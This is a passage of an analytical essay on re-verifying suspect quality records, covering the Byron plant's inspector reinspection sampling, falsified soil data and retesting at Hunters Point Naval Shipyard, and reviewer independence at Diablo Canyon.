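On 13 January 1984, the licensing board refused the licence before the programme had ended, with only a preliminary report in hand. According to the appeal board's final ruling, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, the refusal rested on two contractors. Hatfield Electric had done the electrical work and Hunter Corporation the piping. Other contractors had similar weaknesses, but Commonwealth Edison was having all of their work reinspected.

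The board criticised the company but did not call it unfit to run a quality programme. Cassel (1984), a lawyer for local groups opposing the licence, reports that the board found the company had begun to deal with its contractors' problems too late but was catching up. The board had not found widespread hardware faults, but it was not confident that anyone would have discovered them if they existed. It also noted that nobody had shown the sample to be statistically significant and reliable.

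In May 1984 the appeal board agreed, in decision ALAB-770, that the evidence so far did not justify a licence. But it held that the licensing board should have waited for the final results, and it sent the case back for a further hearing on whether the programme had shown that Hatfield's and Hunter's inspectors were competent. The appeal board reasoned that competent inspectors could be presumed to have found any construction defects that might affect safety. The licensing board added a third contractor, Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory (PTL), which did independent testing at the site.

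### How the company chose its sample

Commonwealth Edison's *Summary of the Testimony of Louis O. Del George on Contention 1* (1984) describes a programme that covered eight of the 19 contractors that had done safety-related work. Those eight did about 93% of that work. The programme left out five of the others because nobody could reach or recreate their inspections.

For two contractors, the company selected every inspector who had work that could be re-checked. For the other six, including Hatfield, Hunter and PTL, it listed the inspectors by date of certification and selected the first and every fifth one after that. The NRC's senior resident inspector then added two to four names to each contractor's group, so that the sample would include anyone the agency found suspect. In all, the company sampled 110 of 356 inspectors.

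Del George, the executive who managed the programme's development, acknowledged that the sample had no formal statistical basis. He said it rested on an engineering judgement that about 20% of a small population reliably represents the whole. He also pointed out that the company sampled 23 inspectors from Hatfield, where a military sampling standard would have required only 13. The NRC staff accepted the sample on similar grounds. In testimony filed by Lewis (1984), they said they had no reason to believe that significant defects existed and too little evidence to suggest that the inspectors were incapable.

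If ten of Hatfield's 86 inspectors had been incompetent, a random sample of 23 would have missed all ten about 4% of the time, according to the sampling formula adjusted for a small population. If five had been incompetent, it would have missed all five about 20% of the time. Adding inspectors the NRC suspected should have made such a miss less likely, but a clean result was still compatible with a few incompetent inspectors.

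For each inspector in the sample, the contractor tried to repeat every accessible inspection from that person's first 90 days on the job. The company reasoned that badly trained people make most of their mistakes early, so this period would be the hardest test. An inspector generally needed at least 50 repeatable inspections in that time, or 25 at the two testing laboratories.

The pass mark was 95% agreement for what the company called objective inspections, such as measurements, and 90% for subjective ones. The only subjective inspections in this programme were visual examinations of welds.

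Measurements were scored strictly. If the original inspector had recorded a distance of 3 feet 2 inches and the second inspector measured 3 feet 1 5/16 inches, that counted as a disagreement even if the design allowed either distance.

When an inspector fell short, the next 90 days of that person's work of the same type were re-checked. After a second failure, the contractor reinspected all the accessible work of that type that the person had inspected, and the company enlarged the contractor's sample of inspectors by up to half. The sample was thus widened according to the likely cause of the problem, as a good rule requires.

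The second chance favoured borderline inspectors. With the minimum of 50 welds in each period, an inspector whose true rate of agreement was 88% would pass the first period about 44% of the time, and at least one of the two periods about 68% of the time. Many inspectors had far more items than that, so chance affected their results less.

### What the reinspections found

The table uses the company's counts. For Hatfield, the NRC staff reported about 7,000 more objective items and 900 fewer weld items.

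| Contractor | Inspectors sampled | Objective items | Agreement | Weld items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield | 23 of 86 | 60,245 | 96.5% | 27,538 | 92.8% |
| Hunter | 22 of 84 | 69,624 | 99.0% | 3,725 | 97.1% |
| PTL | 23 of 85 | 6,016 | 98.9% | 6,137 | 85.3% |

Every sampled inspector at the three firms passed on objective items. On welds, one inspector at Hatfield, one at Hunter and three at PTL did not pass for their first 90 days. Four of those five had done no later weld inspections, so the company could not test them again. It classified their qualifications as indeterminate and tested substitutes from the list, who passed.

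That is a weak point in the design, because ordinary acceptance sampling does not allow a failed item to be replaced with another. The company kept the four inspectors' results in its data and had their discrepancies evaluated, but it did not count them as failures that required a larger sample. This matters because the numbers were small. By the NRC staff's count, only eight Hatfield inspectors had their weld work tested, and one of them fell short.

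The fifth inspector, at PTL, failed in the second period as well. PTL reinspected all the accessible welds he had inspected, and the company extended the sample to the four remaining PTL weld inspectors whose work was accessible. All four passed.

The programme was set up because inspectors' qualification papers were deficient, but the one inspector it found unqualified had completed his training and passed his exams. Commonwealth Edison's *Summary of the Testimony of Walter J. Shewski on Contention 1* (1984) describes his certification file as "complete and accurate". Conversely, the NRC's resident inspector had decided that one Hatfield weld inspector was not properly certified, because much of his experience was on work unrelated to safety, yet that inspector scored 96.9%. Two cases are too few to show how well paperwork predicts competence in general, but they show why a contractor might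 check the work as well as the file.

PTL's overall agreement on welds was below the 90% that each inspector had to reach. The figure pools everyone's results, so the inspector who failed probably pulled it down. The company also blamed the welds. Many were small, the drawings gave no clear tolerance for their size, and the original inspectors had judged them without gauges.

A weld can be safe even when inspectors disagree about it. Sargent & Lundy, the plant's designer, compared the discrepancies with current design tolerances and used calculations or engineering judgement to assess those outside the tolerances. It found none that mattered to the design, a stricter test than whether they mattered to safety. Contractors still repaired every discrepancy that broke the mechanical engineers' code for items such as pressure piping. They repaired only some of the rest.

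### Whether the second inspectors were right

The contractors used their own staff to re-check their firms' inspections. Supervisors made sure that nobody re-checked their own work, but inspectors could have re-checked the work of friends.

The evidence conflicts on whether the second inspectors knew whose work they were re-checking. The NRC staff testified that controls kept them from knowing who had done the original inspection or what that person had found. In Commonwealth Edison's *Summary of Direct Testimony of Richard P. Tuetken* (1984), Tuetken said that in most cases they did know who the original inspector was, because the documents they worked from carried that person's name or initials. He is probably the better witness on this point, since he ran the programme and the admission did not help his employer.

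Knowing the original inspector's name did not necessarily bias the result. By the time of the reinspections, 57% of Hatfield's original inspectors and 61% of Hunter's had left the site. An NRC welding inspector who looked at a selection of the re-checked welds found no missed defects and thought many of the second inspectors had been too strict.

The company set up two outside checks that worked in opposite directions. For welds that the second inspectors had rejected, it brought in what it called third-party reviewers, nearly all of them senior inspectors from Sargent & Lundy and Daniels Construction. They overturned 1,150 of the 3,136 rejections at Hatfield, 12 of 121 at Hunter and 94 of 999 at PTL. At Hatfield, this raised overall agreement on welds from about 88.6% to 92.8%.

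The review covered only rejected welds, so it could raise an inspector's score but never lower it. The company answered that the original rejections were too harsh, which may well be true. The measure would have been fairer if the reviewer had also looked at a random sample of accepted welds, without knowing which welds the inspector had rejected.

The other check did cover accepted work. In August and September 1983, PTL staff re-checked about 1,185 items that 17 of the second inspectors at six contractors had passed. After a further review of the rejected welds, only nine items, fewer than 1%, turned out to be wrong. The company took this as proof that the second inspectors had not favoured their colleagues.

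For Hunter, PTL checked only 80 items and found them all correct. If those items were a random sample, the result gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3.7% of the accepted items were wrong. PTL was also an awkward choice because its own inspectors were among those in doubt. The company said that PTL's staff had no known connection with Hatfield's or Hunter's employees, but the NRC staff said PTL had supplied inspectors to Hatfield during construction.

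### The inspections nobody could repeat

Inspectors could repeat about 80% of the inspections Hatfield had made before it revised its certification procedures, about 70% of Hunter's and well under half of PTL's. The inspections they could not repeat included checks of conduit buried in concrete, the tightness of some bolts and the tension on cables as crews pulled them into place.

The company argued that it could still draw conclusions about the hidden work. The same people had often inspected both hidden and visible items, under the same certification rules. Pipe inside concrete needed much the same checks as pipe in the open air.

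That argument is reasonable for pipe but weaker for cable tension, because no visible item tests the same skill. It also depends on the hidden work having been no harder to do or to inspect. Some work classed as "inaccessible" could also be reached with more effort. In a separate Hatfield reinspection, the contractor had treated the connections on 345 cable-tray hangers as inaccessible because they were behind fireproofing or inside walls. When the NRC asked for a reinspection with the fireproofing removed, 11 hangers had genuine discrepancies, which engineers were still assessing when Del George testified.

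### The opponents' case and the final ruling

The Rockford League of Women Voters and its allies took their main objection to the appeal board in November 1984. Cassel and Wright (1984), in *Intervenors' Supplemental Brief on Appeal*, argued that the programme had ignored how much each item mattered to safety. It selected every fifth inspector and re-checked every repeatable inspection from the first 90 days, regardless of what they had inspected. As a result, it missed two of Hatfield's 11 inspection types and five of Hunter's 48, and it included a disproportionate number of paperwork checks.

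They gave the extreme example of re-checking only documents. The second inspectors would then have found no dangerous defects, and the result would have provided little or no assurance about the plant.

Tuetken had sorted the inspections into four groups by their importance to safety, and the opponents wanted the results grouped the same way. That might have shown that some important groups needed more checks. The opponents also noted that the company's own expert on the quality of the work had said he could not conclude from the main report of February 1984 alone that the work was adequate.

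The licensing board excluded much of the opponents' expert evidence on these points. One of their witnesses, a sampling statistician, would have testified that a sound programme requires higher reliability from inspections that matter more. Another, a reliability engineer, wanted the company to begin by working out how each system could fail and what would follow. On 16 October 1984 the board ruled for the company and authorised the licences. It found the inspectors competent and also found the quality of Hatfield's and Hunter's work adequate.

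The appeal board upheld the decision on 20 December 1984, in ALAB-793. It answered the main objection by saying that the opponents had misread its earlier order. The programme had to show that the inspectors were competent, because doubt about their competence was the only reason to suspect the hardware. It did not have to re-examine enough of the most important hardware to show that the hardware was sound. At oral argument, the opponents' lawyer conceded that neither the statistician's excluded criticism nor the failure analysis had any bearing on the inspectors' competence.

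The opponents had also objected to the choice of the first 90 days. Their witness Dev Kochhar testified that inspectors become bored and less attentive with repetitive work, so early results would make their work look better than it was overall. The appeal board replied that the issue was whether the inspectors had been properly trained and qualified when they began, and that Kochhar's short-term studies did not support his theory.

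Another complaint was that Sargent & Lundy had relied on engineering judgement without defining its criteria in advance, and that an outside firm should have done the evaluation. The board found no evidence that Sargent & Lundy's judgements were flawed or that its role as the plant's designer had influenced them. The opponents' engineer had reviewed many of the evaluations but could describe only one alleged inconsistency, in how two groups of engineers treated repeated loads. The board attributed this to the different codes that applied to each group's components.

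### From inspectors to hardware

The appeal board's reasoning depends on the presumption that competent inspectors find the defects that matter. People normally treat inspection records this way, and the presumption was a fair answer to a case that began with deficient certificates. But it is weak support for conclusions about the hardware itself. Kochhar's objection is stronger here than the board allowed, because a well-trained inspector who has stopped paying attention can miss a bad weld. The board itself said the programme was designed to measure capability, not performance.

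An inspector could pass even if the second inspector disagreed about one weld in ten, and at Hatfield the overall rate of disagreement was about one in 14. Unless the sampled work was unusual, many of the welds that nobody re-checked must have had similar discrepancies. The argument for leaving those welds alone was that Sargent & Lundy had found no discrepancies serious enough to affect the design.

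The scope of that finding is unclear. Del George testified that the firm had evaluated every discrepancy, but the appeal board said the firm had evaluated only a sample of Hatfield's discrepant welds.

Hunter's second inspectors re-checked 3,725 weld items, and none had a defect that mattered to the design. If the items were an independent random sample, the formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,200 of Hunter's welds had such a defect. But the items came from the early work of only 17 inspectors. If missing a serious defect depends mainly on the inspector, the effective sample size is closer to 17 than to 3,725, and 17 clean results give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 16% of inspectors would miss one. The truth probably lies between these limits, but the programme was not designed to determine where.

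The company said the programme was meant to validate its certification practices, not to confirm the overall quality of construction, although it thought the results supported a strong inference about quality. The licensing board said the data had limited value as a measure of work quality, but it was impressed that so many reinspections had found nothing significant.

To test the hardware, engineers would sample the hardware itself. They could divide it into something like Tuetken's four groups, draw a separate random sample from each and set the strictest limit for the most important group. In that group, for example, they might require 299 clean items. They would also check every item whose failure alone could cause an accident.

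Commonwealth Edison did have some more direct evidence. Since September 1982, PTL had been inspecting everything in chosen parts of the plant, or everything connected with chosen equipment, against the design documents. By the time of the hearing, it had made more than 69 of these inspections, covering over 25,000 mechanical items and a similar number of electrical ones. Commonwealth Edison reported that they had revealed no significant construction discrepancies. These inspections can catch a bad weld regardless of who approved it. How well they represented the rest of the plant depends on how PTL and the company chose what to inspect.

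## When records were falsified: the Hunters Point clean-up and the dispute over partial retesting

At Byron, the company could re-check some of the work of an inspector whose training was in doubt and use the results to judge the rest. This works less well when records were falsified, because a person who invents results chooses when to do so, and re-checking the work they did honestly reveals little about the work they faked.

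The clean-up of the former Hunters Point Naval Shipyard in San Francisco shows how much harder falsified records make re-verification. Workers there passed off clean soil as soil from places that might be radioactive, and the Navy eventually decided not to rely on any of its contractor's data. The Navy, its regulators and local campaigners have argued ever since over how much of the ground to dig up and test again.

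### Error and falsification

The shipyard's records had both problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the clean-up, described a plain error in its comments on the Navy's first review of the data. (Most of what follows about that review comes from EPA (2017).) The on-site laboratory tested for radium-226 by measuring a gamma ray it emits, but did not count each sample for long enough to detect radium at the required level. This error affected samples in much the same way regardless of who had collected them. If the samples are genuine and the laboratory has kept them, a technician can count them again for longer.

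A longer count does nothing for a substituted sample, because it gives an accurate reading of the wrong soil.

Falsification also follows a different pattern from error. Workers who fake samples to save effort will do it where the work is hardest, such as on rocky ground, while those who want to hide contamination will do it where contamination is worst, because a high reading means more digging. In both cases, the genuine samples come from places unlike those where samples were faked. Fakes also tend to cluster by person and period, since they usually require a willing crew and a supervisor who orders or tolerates the practice.

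Finally, falsified results are almost always passes. A dishonest contractor's high readings are therefore more believable than its low ones, even though everybody wants to rely on the low ones. Suppose a contractor faked the results for 50 of 100 plots, and analysts can spot 80% of the fakes without flagging any genuine results. They would flag 40 plots, and 10 of the remaining 60, or one in six, would still have faked results.

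### The clean-up and the first suspicions

The Navy ran a radiological defence laboratory at Hunters Point from 1946 to 1969. After the Second World War, crews at the shipyard sandblasted ships contaminated in nuclear weapons tests in the Pacific. In 1989 the site became part of the Superfund programme, which deals with the most contaminated land in the United States. The Navy divided the shipyard into lettered parcels, to be cleaned and handed to the city one by one for housing.

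The U.S. Navy hired Tetra Tech EC to do much of the radiological work. Drains and sewers might have leaked radioactive waste, so the work included digging out the old lines, scanning the soil, removing whatever was contaminated and testing what remained. The Navy's *Hunters Point Naval Shipyard Radiological Reevaluation Areas* lists 28 miles of trench lines and more than 50,000 soil samples. Crews were supposed to take some samples at points spread across each area, and extra "biased" samples where scan readings were highest.

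In October 2012, a Navy reviewer noticed unusual results from one site. The *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue* (2023), written by Berkeley Law's Environmental Law Clinic for the campaign group Greenaction, describes them, taking many of the details from Tetra Tech's own later report. Workers had sampled the site twice before finishing the clean-up and once afterwards. All 36 samples in the last set were low in radium, as intended, but they were also low in potassium-40, a natural radioactive form of potassium found in ordinary soil. Removing radium contamination should not remove potassium-40, so the soil most likely came from somewhere else.

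The Navy let Tetra Tech investigate itself. In its April 2014 report, the company conceded that the samples had not come from the places recorded on the forms. They were nearly identical in colour, unlike the earlier sets, and may have come from another part of the yard or from a pile of drill cuttings. The company said it couldn't determine who was responsible. It also counted about 2,500 samples with low potassium since the start of 2008, far more than 36, though some may have been genuine because soils differ. The Navy still treated the company's data as valid for several years.

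The NRC, which regulated Tetra Tech's use of radioactive materials, reached a settlement with the company over soil sample records that the NRC said technicians had falsified. In June 2017, Greenaction gave the NRC sworn statements from former workers, who described discarding samples that came back too radioactive, altering scan data and inventing surveys of buildings. They also said the faking had begun before 2009, whereas the false samples identified in Tetra Tech's report dated from March 2011 to August 2012.

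Two Tetra Tech supervisors, Stephen Rolfe and Justin Hubbard, pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Each received an eight-month federal prison sentence in 2018, Mission Local (2026) reports.

### How the data exposed the fakes

By then the Navy was reviewing the contractor's data, which it says included more than 900,000 results. Confessions and sworn statements could identify only some of the falsified results, so analysts had to search the data for the rest.

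They could do this because a genuine measurement leaves several records that should agree. A crew scans the ground, holds a detector still over chosen spots for a "static" reading, collects soil, weighs it, fills in a form and sends some of the soil to a second laboratory. A forger has to make all these records agree and also imitate the natural variation of real soil. The table lists the main checks on soil data.

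| What reviewers compared | What honest work should produce | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Times on the custody forms | Irregular gaps, since one sample could take 40 minutes | One worker logged samples exactly every five minutes, another every three |
| Workers' locations | One place at a time | One worker apparently collecting soil at two sites at once |
| Static readings within a trench | Variation from spot to spot | In some trenches, a range too narrow for readings from different spots |
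| Biased and ordinary samples | Higher results in biased samples | Lower results in biased samples in a few trenches |
| Results from two laboratories | Broad agreement | Some results more than ten times as high as the other laboratory's |
| Weights of the same sample | The same weight at both laboratories | Significant differences in some samples from Parcel B |

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. A patch of ground may be unusually uniform, and two laboratories can disagree because one is careless. Several signs together are stronger evidence of falsification. If a trench with no falsified data had a one-in-ten chance of showing each of two signs, and the signs were independent, only one such trench in 100 would show both. But a careless laboratory could easily cause both, so the real figure might be much higher. EPA found more than one type of warning sign in most of the Parcel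 G trenches.

The reviewers also searched the forms for the names of people whom former workers had implicated. Of 43 trench forms in Parcel G that the Navy had not marked for resampling, 23 included one of those names. EPA cautioned that this did not prove anyone had falsified those results or any others. The names are useful for deciding where to look first, much as Byron's owner looked further into the work of inspectors who had failed.

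### How much of the data was unreliable

In a draft review in September 2017, the Navy recommended resampling 15% of the soil units in Parcel B and 49% of those in Parcel G. EPA and two California agencies reviewed the same data and considered 90% of the units in Parcel B and 97% of those in Parcel G suspect. The two parcels held about 40% of the soil units that Tetra Tech had worked on.

Much of the gap arose because the agencies counted different things. According to ENR's *Radioactive Soil Scandal Continues at Former San Francisco Naval Shipyard*, the Navy's percentages covered only possible falsification, while EPA's also included poor quality control. Critics sometimes missed this distinction. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2018), a group opposed to the Navy's plans, wrote that only 3% of one parcel's units had no signs of falsification, but EPA had found that 3% had no signs of falsification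 or other serious problems. In Parcel B, EPA found fewer signs of deliberate falsification and more signs of poor record-keeping than in Parcel G, such as trench reports with no scan data.

EPA's count is more useful for deciding what to retest, because a buyer of the land needs to know whether the soil is clean, and a missing scan leaves that as uncertain as a forged one. The Navy's narrower count is a better guide to whom to punish.

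The Navy had conceded in its draft that nobody could be sure of finding every case of falsification, and it proposed some sampling beyond the units it had flagged. EPA agreed, and objected to the label "No Further Action" for units where the Navy had found no signs of falsification. In comments the following March, EPA (2018) wrote that nobody should use any of Tetra Tech's samples or data to make decisions about the site. By August it had found signs that 90% to 97% of the data from six parcels were unreliable.

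The Navy had hoped to save some work by analysing stored soil samples again. EPA rejected the idea because crews had recorded satellite coordinates for only a minority of samples, some custody forms were missing or false, and former workers said that samples had spilled on the floor of the storage building. Even a perfect analysis could not show where the soil had come from, so it could not prove that a trench was clean, though it could still help to expose fake samples.

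The building surveys were also unreliable. In March 2018, a Navy report on 28 buildings concluded that the surveys "have been falsified and cannot be used", according to PEER's *Hunters Point Radiation Problems Worsen* (2018). PEER, which supports public employees who report wrongdoing, obtained the Navy report. In more than half of the buildings, the same strings of readings appeared repeatedly, as if someone had copied and pasted them. In nearly all the survey units, workers had also moved the detector at the wrong speed. A detector that passes over a surface too quickly can miss radiation, so even some of the genuine scans were of little use.

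### The settlement

Tetra Tech denied that the misconduct was widespread. ENR's *Tetra Tech-U.S. Cleanup Dispute in San Francisco Grows* reported that in court the company mainly blamed two former employees who had falsified soil samples in 2012, and said it had dealt with the matter with the Navy. The timing of the low-potassium samples and the copied building data make this account hard to accept as complete, but they don't show who else took part or how many managers knew.

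The U.S. Department of Justice joined whistleblowers' lawsuits against Tetra Tech EC in 2018. In November 2025, the judge refused to approve a proposed $57 million settlement, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Tetra Tech EC, Inc*. He approved a settlement for the same amount in August 2026, nearly 13 years after the first suit. The whistleblowers' share was 21%, or about $12 million, according to Daily Journal's *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement* (2026). Under a separate agreement described in the Federal Register, the company is to pay $40 million towards the clean-up.

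The settlement ended the claims without a trial, so no court had to decide how extensive the falsification was. It also did not help people who had bought homes on Parcel A, the only part of the yard with finished housing. Earlier that month, the same judge had ruled that Tetra Tech was not liable for the economic losses of more than 300 homeowners (Maxwell, 2026, *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard Cleanup*).

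### The retesting plan

The retest began with Parcel G and was planned in two phases. In the first, crews would dig up 33% of the former trenches and test the soil. In the second, they would leave the other 67% in the ground, scan the surface and drill out narrow cores to sample below it. The plan is often described as retesting one-third of the contractor's work, which is therefore only partly right. The U.S. Navy (2018) could say that it would sample and scan every area where Tetra Tech had collected data, even though most of the trenches would not be dug up. The Committee to Bridge the Gap counted 21 of 63 trench units in the first phase, along with 14 of 28 soil units at a former building site. It also complained that the Navy had not said in the draft what would happen to 107 units of fill, the soil that crews had used to refill the trenches.

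The first third was a targeted sample, not a random one. In its August comments on the draft plan, EPA (2018) wrote that the regulators had chosen the trenches most likely to cause concern. They considered whether a known source of contamination lay upstream, whether the data showed signs of falsification or poor quality, what former workers had alleged, and what the regulators' own field tests had found. EPA agreed with 11 of the Navy's choices but wanted to swap four others for trenches it ranked among the highest priorities. EPA would not accept a trench merely because it was next to another one and so convenient to dig.

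EPA also insisted on a trigger that was missing from the Navy's draft. If even one sample in the first phase showed contamination, crews would have to excavate and test all the remaining trenches. EPA warned that it might begin a formal dispute if the Navy left this out. The Navy issued its final plan in June 2019, and Greenaction says it included the trigger.

EPA accepted partial excavation partly because Superfund investigations usually start in the places of greatest concern. If the worst-looking third of the trenches proved clean, the rest would probably be clean too. The agency also wanted those places tested quickly. If the first phase found contamination, the other trenches would no longer be presumed clean and would have to be excavated as well.

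How reassuring a clean result would be depended on how much contamination people expected. The Navy thought there might be less than it had once feared, and noted that only 3 of 1,411 bins of soil removed as radioactive waste had exceeded the limit for radium. EPA answered that crews had dug out a foot of soil around each hot spot, so a few samples from a large bin would probably miss the small contaminated part. EPA returned to the Navy's 2008 assumption that pipes could have leaked anywhere along their length, and would keep to it until reliable new data showed otherwise.

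The trigger also needed a definition of contamination. The clean-up goal for radium was 1 picocurie per gram (a picocurie is a very small unit of radioactivity) above the natural background. The Navy had been using a background of 0.485, but said that American soil averages about 1 and can reach 4. On those figures, some natural soil could exceed the goal. EPA therefore excluded natural radioactivity and fallout from distant weapons tests from the definition, and asked for new background measurements. This was sensible, but it meant that people could still dispute the source of a high reading.

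### What a one-third retest can find

Suppose a site has 100 plots and crews retest 33 of them at random. If one plot is bad, there is a 33% chance they retest it. If three are bad, the chance that all three are among the 67 untested plots is (67 × 66 × 65) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 30%, so the chance of retesting at least one is about 70%. With five bad plots, it is about 87%. This is the clean-sample formula from Byron, adjusted for a small batch.

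| Bad plots among 100 | Chance that a random 33 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 87% |

A one-third retest will therefore probably detect widespread contamination but miss a single contaminated plot. Under a trigger like EPA's, finding one contaminated plot is enough to require excavating all the rest. If the retest finds none, any contaminated plots remain in the ground, and finding them depends on the surface scans and cores.

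Choosing the most suspect third of the plots can work much better than choosing a third at random, or somewhat worse. Suppose each bad plot has an 80% chance of being in the chosen third, independently of the others. The crews then have an 80% chance of finding the bad plot if there is only one, and a 99% chance of finding at least one if there are three. But if the forgers took most care over the worst plots, those plots might show the fewest signs of falsification. If each had only a 20% chance of being in the chosen third, the crews would find at least one of three only 49% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. EPA reduced this danger by also using site history, workers' accounts and field tests, which more careful forgery of the records would not have changed. Crews could also add a few plots chosen at random to check whether the suspicions were well aimed.

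Crews are more likely to miss clustered contamination if they retest whole blocks of neighbouring plots. Suppose the five bad plots are all in one block. If crews retest one-third of the blocks, their chance of finding any contamination falls from 87% to 33%, because they will test either all five bad plots or none. EPA was right to refuse trenches chosen because they were next to each other.

All these figures assume that a retest never misses a bad plot. If it misses half of them, the chance of finding contamination when five of the 100 plots are bad drops from 87% to about 60%. The scanning equipment in the Navy's draft plan could not detect caesium-137 at the clean-up goal, so the plan had to rely on soil samples to find it. EPA's statistician calculated that each unit would need 25 samples, instead of the customary 18, to give the confidence the Navy wanted.

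### Greenaction's case for retesting everything

The trigger soon led to a dispute. According to Greenaction's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the retest found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in Parcel G in 2021, and the Navy then broke its agreement by not retesting all of Tetra Tech's soil work there. In an earlier notice, the group said that at least 23 samples had exceeded the clean-up standard and that crews had also found radioactive objects.

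The Navy rejected the strontium results from the first samples and switched laboratory methods, from Method 905 to the Eichrom method. Greenaction accused the Navy of trying to invalidate its own data.

In July 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed this part of the suit. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the work plan allowed changes to the sampling programme if the Navy approved a formal request, which it had done. Greenaction could not identify any term of the plan that the change violated.

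The ruling settled only whether the Navy was allowed to change methods, not which method was right. The first method may well have given false positives. But when a single result can force an owner to dig up the other two-thirds of a site, the owner has a strong reason to find fault with that result. If the owner may also change the test after seeing the result, it can weaken the trigger without removing it from the plan. It would be better to choose the method in advance and, if doubts arise, have an outside laboratory analyse portions of the same samples by both methods, along with some samples of known strontium content.

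By then the Navy had moved partway towards Greenaction's position. In July 2024, after Greenaction sued, the Navy announced that it would retest two of three disputed parcels. Greenaction's *Amended Complaint* (2024) objected that no enforceable document committed the Navy to retesting everything.

The rest of the case concerned the clean-up review that the law requires every five years. Greenaction argued that the Navy could not show that its remedies were protecting people, because it had discarded the old data and gathered too little to replace it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum Supporting the Navy's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) answered that the Navy had openly identified the fraud as a problem and had recommended finishing the retest. The department argued that Greenaction was trying to turn a periodic review into a "do-over" of the whole clean-up.

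The judge ruled for the Navy in March 2026, despite an analysis that put cancer risks above the acceptable range, according to Law360's *Greenaction for Health and Environmental Justice v. United States Department of the Navy*. He dismissed the case with prejudice, so Greenaction cannot bring the same claims again. According to Courthouse News' *Navy ducks suit over radioactive waste cleanup of San Francisco shipyard*, he found that without reliable soil tests, the Navy had acted reasonably in putting off a decision about long-term safety. But he also wrote that the Navy had not explained why it had made so little progress on the retest in eight years, and that it was hard to see how it could be confident that people nearby were safe now. He could not rule on the finding about short-term safety because Greenaction had chosen not to challenge it.

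A government lawyer has said that the soil testing should be complete by 2032. That would be 20 years after the Navy first noticed the false samples.

### A false alarm from the laboratory

New measurements can be wrong too. In November 2024, a Navy contractor sent air filters from Parcel C to a laboratory, which reported plutonium-239 on one of them above the level that requires follow-up. The Navy received the result in March 2025 but did not share it with EPA until October. In January 2026, both agencies concluded that the laboratory had probably made a mistake.

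EPA (2026) gave several reasons to doubt the high plutonium reading. Workers had scanned the filters before shipping them, and a reading that high should have shown up then. The laboratory analysed the sample again and found no plutonium. It also found contamination on field blanks, which are clean filters that workers handle like the others but never expose to the site's air. Reviewers also found faults in how the laboratory prepared samples and read its instruments. The blanks are probably the best evidence, because the site's air could not have contaminated them. The repeat analysis is weaker evidence because the same laboratory did it.

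Not everyone accepted the explanation. *Locked Doors, Open Questions* (Washington, 2026) describes a public meeting in June, when the plutonium result was still in dispute and hundreds of soil samples were under review.

The agencies examined this laboratory closely because it had reported an alarming result. They would have no such reason to examine a laboratory that wrongly reported clean soil, which is the more dangerous mistake after a fraud made up of false clean results. Blanks cannot reveal that mistake, so someone has to send the laboratory samples containing a known amount of radioactive material and check whether it detects the material. In 2018, EPA had asked the Navy to include both blanks and samples of this kind in the retest.

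## Who may do the re-review: independence at Diablo Canyon and Comanche Peak

At Hunters Point, the Navy first let Tetra Tech investigate its own false samples, and the company reported that it couldn't determine who was responsible. The usual remedy is to bring in someone independent, but people mean at least four things by that word:

- The reviewer took no part in the original work.
- The reviewer has no financial stake in the result.
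- The reviewer is free to choose what to examine.
- The reviewer is free to publish the findings without the owner's approval.

A lack of independence can weaken a re-review in four ways. Engineers who check their own calculations tend to repeat their mistakes, even when they are honest. A consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to understate defects. If the owner decides what the reviewer sees, the reviewer can write a truthful report that covers only the sound parts of the plant. If the owner edits the report, the public may not learn about defects the reviewer found.

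A reviewer can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. At Byron, the "third-party" reviewers who overturned weld rejections included inspectors from Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant. A university metallurgist who examines ten welds from a list the owner supplies had no part in the original work but doesn't control which welds are examined. A campaign group can publish whatever it likes, but it can't get into the plant and usually hopes for a particular result.

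Outsiders had different roles in the reviews at two American nuclear plants in the 1980s. At Diablo Canyon, outside firms managed a review under rules that the NRC approved. At Comanche Peak, the owner ran the review itself and put outsiders in many of the senior posts.

### The mistake at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, has two reactors designed as mirror images of each other. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), also owned the San Bruno pipeline. On 22 September 1981, the NRC licensed PG&E to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5% of full power. Six days later, PG&E reported that engineers had used a drawing of Unit 2 to work out how pipes and equipment in Unit 1 would shake in an earthquake. The mistake affected the annulus, a ring-shaped area inside the containment building. Because of the mix-up, an engineer could apply the correct figure for one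 side of the ring to a pipe on the other.

The doubt that followed was about design control (the system for making sure that engineers work from correct and current information), not forged paperwork. NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) lists weaknesses in how PG&E exchanged information with URS/Blume, a consultancy that did earthquake calculations for the plant, and in how PG&E's own design groups shared Blume's results. NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982) notes that PG&E had not imposed Appendix B's requirements on contractors of this kind until late 1977 or early 1978. A contractor could therefore do a flawless calculation for the wrong building without anyone falsifying a signature.

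The Commission suspended the licence on 19 November 1981, writing that it would not have issued it in September if it had known about the problems. To get the licence back, PG&E had to arrange an independent review of all safety-related earthquake design work that contractors had done before June 1978. The reviewers had to trace how design information had passed from firm to firm, examine each firm's quality controls and repeat a suitable number of calculations. PG&E also had to submit criteria for choosing those calculations and for adding more if problems appeared. A staff letter of the same date, NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), led to a second phase covering other contractors' work and PG&E's own designs. PG&E had to finish that phase before running the plant above 5% of full power.

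The Commission kept the right to approve the reviewers and their plan. Before each decision, the governor of California and the plant's opponents had 15 days to comment. Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the review but dissented from the rest of the order. He thought the suspension unwarranted, because the reactor contained no fuel and PG&E had promised in writing not to load any until the NRC's staff agreed. He also called consulting the plant's adversaries about a technical review "an abnegation" of the Commission's responsibility. He had a point about the suspension, which added little immediate protection, but later events make his objection to consulting outsiders look weaker.

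### The drafts PG&E saw first

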